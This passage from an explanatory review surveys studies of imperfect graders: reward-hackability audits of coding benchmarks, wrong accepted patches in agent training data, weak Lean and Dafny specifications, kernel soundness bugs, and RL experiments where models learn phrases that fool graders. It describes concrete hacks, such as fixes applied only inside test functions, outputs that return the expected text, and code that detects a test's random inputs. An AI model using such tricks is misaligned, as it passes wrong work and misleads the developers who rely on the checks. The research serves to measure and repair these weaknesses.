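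METR lists several other limitations. The study covers part of one benchmark and one way of running the agents. The issues were old, and maintainers lacked the automatic checks they would normally have. They may also have recognized some of the human patches, which would raise the baseline and exaggerate the gap. Most importantly, each model had a single attempt, whereas human developers revise their work after feedback. METR doesn't claim the models were incapable of writing mergeable code, and thinks better prompting could solve many of the problems.

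### Attacking the tests on purpose

As far as anyone knows, the agents in these studies were mostly trying to fix the issue. A system under strong optimization pressure might find errors in the tests that ordinary attempts miss. Rajan had models deliberately look for such errors in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (June 2026, revised November).

The attacking model receives the issue, the tests that a fix has to pass and the first 30 lines of the reference patch. It is told to propose up to three patches that pass the tests without solving the issue. The audit runs the patches the model is most confident about and checks whether those that pass are wrong. It first compares the text to remove copies of the reference patch. For the rest, another model writes a script that calls the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs. The audit runs this script once with the attacker's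 patch and twice with the reference, to discard unstable results. Rajan calls a task hackable if at least one passing patch behaves differently from the reference on any of these inputs.

As the attacker, Claude Sonnet 4 passed the tests on 14 of 49 tasks. On three of them it passed only with the reference fix itself, so the check reduced the share of hackable tasks from 28.6% to 22.4%. Some of the remaining patches were blatant. One looked up which functions were running and applied the fix only inside two functions of the test suite. Another returned the exact text that the test expected.

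The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 did much better with the same prompt. These are the shares of the 49 tasks, averaged over three runs for Sonnet 5.5.

| Attacker | Behaves differently on some input | Behaves differently on an input that the issue states |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Sonnet 5.5, without the reference excerpt | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The last column is the stricter measure, because a patch can differ from the reference on some unusual input and still be a valid fix. On either measure, the rate more than doubled although the tests were exactly the same. This is why Rajan argues that a hackability rate describes the tests and the attacker together. The tests determine which wrong patches would pass. The rate measures how often one attacker, with certain information and a certain number of attempts, finds one of them. Even repeating the attack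 raises it. Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 28 or 29 tasks in each run, but on 35 in at least one of the three. In general, if a single run has a chance q of success on a task, the chance of at least one success in k independent runs is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ,

so a 20% chance per run becomes 49% over three runs. A low rate may mean that the tests are good or only that the attacker was weak, and a rate measured with last year's model may badly understate what next year's model can do.

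More encouragingly, when Sonnet 5.5 wasn't shown the excerpt from the reference patch, 28 of its 91 passing patches were the reference fix, even though it had been told to avoid solving the issue. It may have remembered some of these fixes from training. But when a bug is small, the shortest patch that passes is often the correct one, and in those cases a system that looks for the easiest way to pass will fix the bug properly.

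Rajan also checked whether agents owe their benchmark scores to hackable tasks. Across 134 public submissions, the agents' pass rate was 28.6 points higher on the 28 tasks that Sonnet 5.5 had hacked in its first run than on other tasks of similar difficulty. Most of this gap arose because most of the hackable tasks were easier to pass. Sonnet 5.5 passed only 32 tasks by any means, including honest fixes, and the agents did 27.1 points better on those too. After pooling the three runs, Rajan still found a modest additional effect.

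The audit covers only 2 of the benchmark's 12 projects, but newer benchmarks have similar weaknesses. One-shot attacks by Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 23 of 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro V2, whose maintainers had just spent 404 hours repairing it, and on 9 of 112 tasks from DeepSWE. On Terminal-Bench 4.1, where agents work in a command line, they succeeded on only 2 of 62. One of those was a Lean proof that passed after a custom command had disabled part of the proof checking. A more persistent attacker failed on all 61 scientific tasks that it completed, but unsuccessful attacks don't prove that a grader is sound. When Rajan corrupted the correct outputs for 40 scientific tasks in simple ways, five of the graders accepted some of the corrupted versions. One still gave full marks when every optimum in the results had been replaced with a missing value.

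### Wrong fixes in training data and on leaderboards

Besides hackable tasks, which show what tests could accept, Rajan examined patches that tests had accepted, in records that developers used or released for training agents. The largest set contains 5,016 records of an agent's work on tasks from a collection called SWE-smith. The set's developers kept each record because its final patch passed the tests, then trained a model, SWE-agent-LM-32B, on them.

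Of 873 patches from this set, 61% behaved differently from the reference on some input, and 19.4% did so on an input that the issue described. Many of these differences were harmless, such as a different order or format. An AI reviewer judged 60 patches, or 6.9%, to be wrong. A second reviewer, which didn't see the first one's verdicts, agreed on 56 of the 60 and judged 32 others wrong. The estimate therefore ranges from 6.4%, counting only patches that both reviewers judged wrong, to 10.5%, counting those that either did. No person labelled these cases. The wrong patches include a login service that no longer checked signatures or required a secure connection, and a function that detected the test's random numbers and looked up the answers in a table.

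| Accepted work | Number checked | Judged wrong |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith training data | 873 | 60 (6.9%) |
| R2E-Gym training data | 485 | 26 (5.4%) |
| Open-SWE-Traces training data | 384 | 9 (2.3%) |
| DeepSWE leaderboard, five top models | 1,344 | 12 (0.9%) |
| Terminal-Bench 2 leaderboard | 142 | 4 (2.8%) |

These rates are low, but they depend on strict rules of evidence. On the DeepSWE leaderboard, 542 of the patches differed from the reference on a stated requirement. Two AI reviewers both called 47 of them wrong, and a stricter review confirmed only 12. Rajan notes that another audit, TestJack, rejected 43.5% of passing DeepSWE runs, using different runs and a different rule for what counts as wrong.

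Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, found a much higher rate in SWE-Gym, another collection of training tasks. They had a small model attempt the tasks and collected 1,854 distinct patches that passed. They counted a patch as wrong only if two AI systems judged it incorrect and a script showed that it changed some behaviour that the reference patch left unchanged. By this rule, 26.1% of the patches were wrong and another 37.3% were undetermined. Two of the researchers checked 15 of the patches counted as wrong. One agreed on 10 and the other on 12, so the true figure for this kind of error may be closer to 20%.

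A weaker model writes more wrong patches, so more of them end up among those that pass. This probably explains part of the difference from the leaderboards, but it can't explain all of it, because even on tasks where the small model passed every time, at least 19% of its passing patches were wrong.

### Tests that reject correct work

Tests can also reject correct code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required specific implementation details. For example, one test file imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that didn't appear in the issue, so a correct patch that used a different name would fail. In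 another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the issue didn't describe, often because the original developers had fixed several problems at once. Another 5.1% had other flaws.

OpenAI had picked these tasks because a model kept failing them, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the benchmark as a whole. It does mean that at least 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%, have serious flaws, even after 93 developers screened them. METR's maintainers found far fewer false rejections, but they looked at only 27 issues, and the weaker models in that study presumably failed more often for legitimate reasons.

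If a test requires a name that the issue doesn't give, a model can pass by reproducing the original fix from its training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the model's written reasoning included a parameter from Django's release notes that the issue didn't call for but the tests required. A higher score on such tasks shows that more of the answers were in the model's training data, which is another way a score can fail to measure skill.

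OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks were broken. The figure was 27.4% in an AI-assisted review and 34.1% in a review by human engineers. The two reviews differed most on tests that check too little and so let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers chose this as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the AI-assisted review.

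Both kinds of error arise because developers wrote the tests for one particular fix, so the tests can be too specific about some of its details and ignore others completely. In SWE-Gym, where a quarter of the passing patches were wrong, Zhang and colleagues also found that 55% of 2,001 tasks had a test that rejected a reasonable alternative fix. Users of test suites like these therefore cannot assume that either a pass or a rejection is correct.

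Tests are hard to improve because a stricter test may reject more correct work. Rajan had a model write tests to block known wrong patches. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed on the reference patch, for reasons such as a wrong import path or an assertion that was the reverse of the documented behaviour. An AI judge was not much help in sorting them. Of its verdicts that a test blocked a wrong patch, 61 could be checked by execution, and 30 of those were false. In one version of the experiment, the judge marked 7 of 8 hackable tasks as repaired, but execution confirmed only one.

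Developers can catch these mistakes by running each new test on both the reference patch and the wrong one. Using this check, Rajan obtained working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the SWE-smith data. But because the check uses only two patches, it doesn't show whether the new test would also reject a correct patch that solves the issue differently.

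## Proof checkers and wrong specifications

Test suites accept wrong code partly because they try only some inputs. A proof covers every case, so a proof checker is the hardest test of the first premise. The checker may make no mistakes about what it checks, in which case wrong work can pass only if someone gave it the wrong specification.

### Why searching harder doesn't help a false theorem

Lean uses a small trusted program, called the kernel, to check untrusted proofs (Freer and Subramanian, *Lean*, 2026). Anyone can write a proof, including an AI system, but only the kernel decides whether it is valid. Suppose one part of a proof shows that A implies B and another part shows A. The kernel works out what each part establishes, confirms that the A in the first is exactly the A in the second, and then accepts B. A long proof consists of a very large number of such steps.

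A checker is sound if it never accepts a proof of a false statement, so a system cannot get a false theorem past it by making more attempts. Repeated attempts can succeed against a fallible grader, such as a test suite. If the grader has a 5% chance of accepting each wrong attempt, independently of the others, it will almost certainly accept at least one of 100 wrong attempts. With a sound checker, more attempts raise the chance of an accepted proof only when the theorem is true.

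Two results of November 2026 show how well this can work. The first concerns the permanent of a matrix, a sum of products that differs from the determinant only in having no minus signs. Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979 that computing it takes more than polynomially many additions and multiplications, a claim known as VP ≠ VNP. Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs on the same day. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives their lower bounds for an n×n matrix. Up to a constant in the exponent, they are

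Anthropic: e^((log n)^(4/3))

OpenAI: e^((log n)^(5/4)).

Any polynomial nᵏ equals e^(k log n), and both exponents eventually exceed k log n for every fixed k, so either bound is enough. Anthropic's Lean proof has about 73,000 lines and OpenAI's about 440,000, according to 凤凰网's Chinese news article *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026).

The second result concerns polytopes, shapes with flat sides in any number of dimensions. Huiberts recounts in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that Hirsch asked whether someone walking along the edges of a shape with n sides in d dimensions can always get from one corner to any other in n − d steps. In 2010, Francisco Santos found a counterexample that needed about 5% more. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which allows any polynomial in n and d as the limit, remained open until OpenAI disproved it. Kalai (2026) notes in *The Polynomial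 Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* that the counterexamples need only 2d sides. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* that the proof is Lean-checked and that OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much computing time it took. The computing time doesn't affect whether the proof is valid, though it would matter a great deal if a test suite had been the checker.

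### Proving a different theorem

Lean can't tell whether the theorem in the code is the theorem in the paper. A short example appears in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about using Lean for mathematics. Fermat's Last Theorem concerns positive whole numbers, and somebody might write it in Lean as

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

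This mistake can't lead to wrong work being accepted, because nobody can prove the statement. The dangerous mistakes make a statement easier to prove. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), an audit of five sets of Lean problems, describes two of them. The first is contradictory assumptions, which make a statement vacuous. If x has to be both positive and negative, any conclusion follows. The second involves subtracting natural numbers. Lean computes 3 − 5 as 0 in that case, which can silently change the problem.

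A statement can also be correct but cover less than the paper does. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, some with Lean code. Of the 290 theorems with Lean code, Xena counted about 38 where the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves an algebra conjecture open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary of it. OpenAI never said that the code covered the main theorems, so this misleads only readers who take "comes with Lean code" to mean that Lean checked the main theorem. However, OpenAI has retracted three of the papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code.

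How much it matters that Lean checked a narrower theorem depends on the case. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) describes six papers in which OpenAI claims that infinitely many spaces have the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. Lean checked only one, but one is enough to disprove the smooth Poincaré conjecture. The gap is more serious in OpenAI's disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how long certain logic problems take to solve. According to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), the Lean proof covers a weaker theorem than OpenAI announced. For its own disproof, Anthropic had AI models compare the Lean version with the printed one, which leaves the last step to AI judges.

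### A sorting program that returns nothing

The same problem arises when developers prove that code is correct. In Dafny, a language designed for such proofs, a developer writes a postcondition, a statement about the output that must hold for every valid input. An automated solver then checks whether the code satisfies the postcondition.

Suppose a sorting program's postcondition is that no element of the output is larger than the next one. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, because an empty list has no elements to be out of order. Here is what happens with the input [2,1,1] as the developer adds conditions.

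| Postcondition | Wrong output that satisfies it |
|---|---|
| In order | [] |
| In order, same length as the input | [0,0,0] |
| In order, same length, same set of values | [1,2,2] |
| In order, each value as often as in the input | none |

Only the last version forces the program to return [1,1,2], though the third looks convincing. If a developer trained an AI system on the first version, returning an empty list would earn the same reward as sorting and take less effort, like the coaching in the teacher example.

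To detect such weaknesses, *DafnyCert* (2026) calls a specification weak if two programs that satisfy it return different outputs for the same valid input. The first version of the sorting specification is weak by this definition because a real sorting program and the one that returns nothing both satisfy it. The definition also includes specifications that are loose on purpose, such as a request for any one of several equally short routes, so a person still has to decide whether the difference in outputs matters.

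### How often specifications are wrong

*A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) gives the most informative figures for mathematics. People wrote and reviewed 50 Lean statements of theorems from papers in this leading journal. AI models then searched the statements for mistakes, and people checked what the models found. Eleven statements (22%) were wrong. In another seven cases, the original paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. The dataset's creators corrected all of these before release and have found no further misstatements since. FormalConjectures, a larger public collection, had 3,604 statements by October 2026 and had merged 511 corrections, though some statements may have needed more than one.

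Statements written by machines are worse. *Magenta* (2026) had a model translate 30 competition problems into Lean many times. About two-thirds of the translations were well-formed, but an AI judge rejected 67% of those as unfaithful to the problem, leaving 22% of the total. The judge may have been wrong about some of them. These figures also overestimate how often a wrong statement leads to an accepted error, because many unfaithful statements are false, and the checker would never accept a proof of those. For example, *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found 16 problems in miniF2F, a widely used set, that had no solution as written.

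In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 solve HumanEval problems in Dafny, using a method and prompt from earlier work. Dafny verified 99.1% of the 1,640 programs. But 94.7% of the verified programs had no postcondition, so Dafny checked things like whether they would eventually stop, but nothing general about their answers. Only 1.9% had a postcondition that referred to a separate specification. The prompt never asked for postconditions, and many of the programs may well be correct, but the 99.1% verification rate doesn't measure correctness.

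Vempaty and colleagues also tested their own system, in which one AI agent writes a specification and every program must have a postcondition that refers to that specification. On two sets of Rust programming tasks, 11.5% and 14.8% of the verified programs still failed hidden tests. A weak specification is the obvious explanation, although a faulty test or a mistake elsewhere in the system could also cause a failure.

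Human review seems to help. For *AxDafny* (2026), people reviewed 250 specifications that a model had helped to write, and revised or removed the vacuous ones. They then tried programs that always return a constant or an empty output, and none verified in the 234 cases where this check applied. The check would catch the first specification in the table, but probably not the third.

### Bugs in the checker

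The kernel is a program and can have bugs. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous conjecture about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. The disproof exploited an error in how the kernel handled certain nested definitions. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of "False", from which any theorem follows, and reported the bug. The developers say they pushed a fix within an hour, in an account quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

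The bug got past Comparator, the recommended defence against dishonest proofs. Comparator starts from a trusted file containing the statement. According to the software index Ecosyste.ms, it checks that the submission uses the same definitions and only permitted axioms, then runs the proof through the kernel again. Users can add nanoda, an independently written checker. Nanoda didn't have this bug, but Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) explains that Kumar had exploited an unrelated bug in nanoda at the same time. Multiplying the error rates of independent graders would therefore have been far too optimistic, because that calculation works for random mistakes but not for a submission designed to get past both.

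Other bugs were easier to contain. A week earlier, the developers had fixed one that Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. That bug didn't affect Comparator, according to Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026). Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes another bug, outside the kernel, in a function that cuts up text. It made a nonsensical proof appear checked, and the developers fixed it too.

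Even proof checkers have had loopholes, and AI systems helped to find several of them. But these loopholes are much easier to repair than those in test suites. A proof of "False" leaves no doubt that the checker is wrong, and a correct fix doesn't require anyone to decide what the checker should have accepted. Stricter software tests, by contrast, often reject correct code.

### Has the gap moved or shrunk?

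One reading of this evidence is that Goodhart's law has moved again, from the checker to the specification. The other is that the gap between what is checked and what is meant has shrunk to a short text that a person can inspect. Fermat's Last Theorem best supports the second reading. Anthropic's Lean proof has 13 million lines, and Xena's author needed a machine with 96 cores to compile it. The theorem's statement takes one line, and a mathematician who knows Lean can see whether it allows the variables to be zero.

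Other statements are longer. Xena reports that one version of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, relies on over 10,000 lines of new definitions. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked those for the most complicated groups. The strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom proved it. If a definition were wrong, the list would probably be missing a real group, and the theorem would be false. A proof is much weaker evidence when a mistake in the statement could make it easier to prove.

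The second reading seems more accurate when a person writes the specification and fixes it before the search. Optimization can then exploit only the mistakes already in it, and each correction benefits everyone who uses the specification later. If the AI system also writes the specification, selecting for verified work favours weak specifications, and the first reading is more accurate. The first premise therefore holds for proof checkers mainly because of what people ask them to check.

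Many theorems built from standard definitions have short specifications, as do algorithms such as sorting whose correct output is easy to define. A developer can also require a fast program to give the same results as a slow, simple one. A general safety property, such as never writing outside a program's own memory, can be specified in a few lines that apply to many programs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code in 123 open-source libraries. Such a proof covers only the stated properties, so a library proved secure in one respect can still compute the wrong answer.

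A proof also covers only the code somebody has verified. In February 2026, Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* reported five vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries that CE Labs had partly verified. CE Labs replied that nobody had found a bug in the verified code. Both statements can be true, but a customer who uses the whole library is exposed to the vulnerabilities either way.

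Much other work has no short specification. Readable code, a helpful answer and the right fix for a vaguely described bug are all hard to define formally. Wang and colleagues were unable to judge some patches, and a proof checker could not have judged them either until somebody decided what the software was supposed to do.

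## Random and systematic grading errors

The second premise is that optimization selects for wrong work that the grader accepts. Whether it does depends on the kind of error the grader makes. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls a grading error random if its probability depends only on whether the work is correct. A grader that passed one in twenty wrong programs, chosen at random, would make random errors. The probability of a systematic error also depends on another feature of the question or output, such as a keyword in the answer. The test suite that passed a function returning a set instead of a sorted list made a systematic error, because it will pass that function every time.

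A model can learn to write whatever triggers a systematic grading error, but it can't learn to exploit random errors, because they don't depend on what it writes. Two graders with the same error rate could therefore have very different effects on training.

### What random errors do to training

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how random errors affect Group Relative Policy Optimization, the algorithm that scores each answer relative to the others in its group. Suppose a share w of the model's answers to a problem are wrong. The grader passes a correct answer with probability TPR, the true-positive rate, and a wrong one with probability FPR, the false-positive rate. The average score is then

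q = (1 − w) × TPR + w × FPR.

The standard deviation of pass-or-fail scores is σ = √(q(1 − q)). With J = TPR − FPR, the algorithm's formula then gives

average advantage of a correct answer = wJ/σ

average advantage of a wrong answer = −(1 − w)J/σ.

The direction of training depends only on the sign of J, the rate at which the grader passes correct answers minus the rate at which it passes wrong ones. Training pushes the model towards correct answers if J is positive, towards wrong answers if J is negative, and in neither direction if J is zero. For example, a grader with a false-positive rate of 20% and a false-negative rate of 10% has J = 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. When half the answers are wrong, this grader gives correct answers an average advantage of about 0.70, compared with 1 from a perfect grader.

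In the simplest version of the model, the share of wrong answers changes at the rate

dw/dt = −η × (J/σ) × w²(1 − w)²,

where η is the learning rate. Any positive J eventually brings w down to zero, so noise changes the speed of learning but not its direction or its end point. Rad and colleagues estimate that training takes roughly twice as long when J is 0.5. The delay grows towards the end, though. If the grader sometimes rejects correct work, the remaining errors shrink in proportion to 1/t instead of 1/t², so halving them takes twice as many steps in total instead of 1.4 times as many.

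To test this, they trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on Python problems and flipped test verdicts at random. The model solved 12.8% of the validation problems before training.

| False-positive rate | False-negative rate | J | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
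| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

Learning reversed direction where the formula predicts, and a grader only slightly worse than chance destroyed nearly all of the model's ability. As Rad and colleagues acknowledge, the experiment doesn't show that noisy runs reach the same end point, because training stopped after 1,410 steps with those runs still behind.

The formula may explain why the two graders with J = 0.3 had different results. On a problem that the model solves 13% of the time, σ is about 0.19 with the grader that only rejects too much and 0.44 with the one that only accepts too much, so the first grader gives a push more than twice as strong at the start. Rad and colleagues instead cite the late-stage rates, but those favour the grader that never rejects correct work, which did worse. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) found the same ordering with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The model's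 average accuracy on six benchmarks fell from 48.4% to 47.8% with 10% false rejections, and to 46.8% with 10% false acceptances.

### What the formula assumes

The most important assumption is that the grader treats all wrong answers alike. Suppose a grader passes 90% of correct answers, 1% of ordinary wrong answers, and every wrong answer that contains a certain phrase. If the phrase appears in 2% of wrong answers, the false-positive rate is about 3% and J is about 0.87, which is high. But wrong answers with the phrase pass more often than correct answers, so training will make them more common. If all wrong answers came to contain the phrase, J would fall to 0.9 − 1 = −0.1. Measuring J before training would not reveal this problem. Rad and colleagues allow J to change during training, but they kept the error rates fixed in their experiments.

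The claim about the end point also assumes that developers don't penalize divergence from the original model. With a penalty, training settles where the push from the grader balances the pull back towards the original model. A smaller J means a weaker push, so more wrong answers remain however long training lasts. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that used such a penalty and a fixed amount of training, in which random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points depending on the model and the noise. They also mention that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were wrong, although J was still 0.4, so a positive J doesn't guarantee that a particular model will learn. Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark with 40% of the rewards wrong, compared with 75.9% when none were wrong.

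Finally, the model has to give a correct answer at least occasionally. If it never does, even a perfect grader has nothing to reinforce.

### Noisy tests and a weak judge

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 of the MBPP programming problems. Each answer's score was the share of the problem's three tests that it passed. The main experiment added noise by swapping passes and fails, with probability p, for the whole group of 16 answers to a problem. It made a new random draw each time the problem came up.

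Reversing all the scores in a group reverses its advantages exactly. If the true advantages are A, the model receives A with probability 1 − p and −A with probability p, which averages to

(1 − p)A − pA = (1 − 2p)A.

Noise at rate p multiplies the average push by 1 − 2p, so the push is 60% as strong as it would be without noise when p is 20%, and 40% as strong when p is 30%. It still points in the right direction as long as p is below one half. J also equals 1 − 2p when both error rates equal p.

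Plesner and colleagues then scored the trained models on 90 other problems, using the correct test results. Each figure here averages two evaluations late in training over several runs.

| Noise | Average score | Change in points | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.890 | | |
| 10% | 0.884 | −0.6 | −3.0 to +1.8 |
| 20% | 0.884 | −0.6 | −2.9 to +1.8 |
| 30% | 0.870 | −2.0 | −4.2 to +0.2 |
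| 40% | 0.806 | −8.4 | −13.1 to −3.8 |

The losses are at most about one point with up to 20% noise and at most about two points with 30%. However, the intervals are wide, and a loss of nearly three points at 20% noise would fit the data. The intervals reflect only the variation between training runs, so a different set of problems would add uncertainty. Plesner and colleagues don't claim to have found a level of noise that is safe in general.

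The (1 − 2p) argument describes only the average update before the algorithm clips large changes, and later steps depend on which groups the noise reversed. It also leaves out a 0.25 penalty for answers without a code block, which the noise did not affect, so the model could learn to produce code in the right format even at 50% noise. Its best score in the 50% runs averaged 0.60, compared with 0.49 before training. Some of the improvement at lower noise levels may therefore also have come from formatting.

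Noise did more harm when it affected answers separately. At a rate of 10%, flipping whole answers one at a time reduced the best score from 0.900 to 0.864, and flipping individual test results reduced it to 0.854. Flipping whole groups left it at 0.891. Each kind of separate noise had only two runs, but the ordering is plausible. If each of 16 answers has a 10% chance of a reversed score, about 81% of groups contain at least one mistake that can change the ranking of the answers. Real errors probably fall between fully separate and group-wide. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) points out that four studies of noise treat errors as independent. According to Gupta and Joshi, it measured a correlation of 0.53 between the grader's failures on eight answers to the same question, though the question's difficulty may explain part of this.

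Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with AI judges, which read the code and predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the best true score was 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the true score peaked at 0.704 and fell to 0.652 by the end of training, while the scores the judge gave rose. Both judges recognized over 90% of the passing results, but the smaller judge was wrong more often when it predicted a pass. This pattern is consistent with overoptimization, but it comes from a single run with each judge, and Plesner and colleagues didn't identify anything specific that the model was exploiting.

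A judge with a blind spot will make the same mistake whenever it grades the same kind of code. The experiments with artificial noise don't include such repeated errors, as Plesner and colleagues acknowledge, so they don't show that a judge with a 20% error rate would be as harmless as 20% random noise.

### Errors that a model can trigger

Egashira and colleagues trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which a program can always compute the right answer. They deliberately added one type of systematic error at a time to an otherwise perfect grader. The models solved about 20% of such problems before training, and the table shows the percentage they solved afterward.

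| Error added to the grader | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Passes half of wrong answers, at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Fails half of correct answers, at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Fails correct answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Passes answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Passes answers containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Passes answers containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

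Systematic rejections did little harm, because the models learned to avoid whatever the grader rejected. Even when the grader failed every correct answer in English, training was slower but still succeeded. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive words that fooled the language detector. But a model can't avoid every such error. If a grader always failed answers about one subject, the model would learn nothing about that subject.

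Systematic acceptances were much worse, for two reasons. With the "Certainly" error, the model usually put the word in front of otherwise sound reasoning. Soon nearly every answer passed, so the advantages fell to zero. The model stopped improving but kept what it had learned, which Egashira and colleagues call a plateau. With the "python" error, the model began writing code that it couldn't run, followed by an invented number. The grader rewarded this as much as a correct answer, so the model lost its ability to do the sums, which the researchers call collapse.

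To see which phrases have which effect, they ran the same experiment with about 60 three-word phrases. For each phrase, they measured how often the untrained model wrote it and how well the answers containing it scored by the true standard. The second measure, the "conditional advantage", is positive when those answers are better than average. Here are four examples.

| Phrase that the grader always passes | Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | True score after training |
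|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

The first two phrases occur in normal correct working, so the model could use them and still get the sum right. "Reason step by" comes from the instructions, and the model ended up repeating them instead of answering. "Let me verify" appeared with equally poor answers but was half as common at the start. It became rarer as the model learned to do the sums, and the loophole stayed unused.

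The overall error rate did not predict these results. In another experiment, the grader accepted answers that were slightly too high or slightly too low. When Egashira and colleagues made it accept errors on only one side, the initial false-positive rate fell, but the models did worse, probably because the grader now pushed their estimates in one direction. When writing "python" earned a pass only half the time, the model no longer exploited the loophole. At 80%, training was much slower but didn't fully collapse. An instruction-tuned model that never wrote "python" learned normally despite the error.

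Using a perfect grader in one step out of ten was mostly enough to restore normal progress where the errors had caused a plateau. These models kept the trigger phrase but combined it with correct reasoning. Preventing the "python" collapse took a perfect grader in every second step. Developers can't supply that if they are using an imperfect grader because a perfect one is too expensive.

These are artificial errors in a simple arithmetic task, whereas real graders have several weaknesses at once. The main pattern did hold for a 32-billion-parameter model.

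### Seven flawed graders and an exact reference

More realistic errors are harder to study because researchers seldom have a perfect standard to compare the grader with. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task that has one. The task involves sets of rules for allowing or blocking an AI agent's actions, such as sending an email. Each decision depends on ten features, including the user's role and whether the message contains passwords. These features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can check them all.

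The model has to explain a decision by citing the features responsible. A set of features is a sufficient reason if it guarantees the decision whatever the other features are, and it is minimal if this stops being true when any feature is left out. Precision is the share of cited features that belong to some minimal reason. Recall is the share of a minimal reason that the explanation includes, using whichever reason fits best. Apart from small penalties for length and for stating the wrong decision, the true score is

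2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Arunkumar and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model with this exact score and with seven flawed versions of it. Before training, they measured each flawed grader's "selection error", the chance that it prefers the worse of two explanations. The model's true score started at 0.731. Where there are two final scores, they come from two runs.

| Grader | Flaw | Selection error | Final true score |
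|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Outcome only | Checks the decision but not the reasons | 0.453 | 0.714 |
| Sufficiency | Checks only whether the cited features guarantee the decision | 0.209 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | Leaves out precision | 0.193 | 0.692 |
| Noise | Misreads each feature with 15% probability | 0.192 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| AI judge | Uses a language model to identify the cited features | 0.090 | 0.865 |
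| Outdated rules | Lacks one of the rules | 0.066 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Coarse categories | Treats similar features as the same | 0.036 | 0.844, 0.806 |

The sufficiency grader is the clearest case of an exploited error. Citing irrelevant features can't make a sufficient reason insufficient, so adding them doesn't lower the score. After training, the first run scored 0.940 on this grader, but its true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. One explanation cited eight features when only three mattered. Its precision was 3/8 and its recall 1, for a true score of 0.55, but the sufficiency grader gave it the maximum score. The explanations didn't get longer, so a check on their length would have missed the problem.

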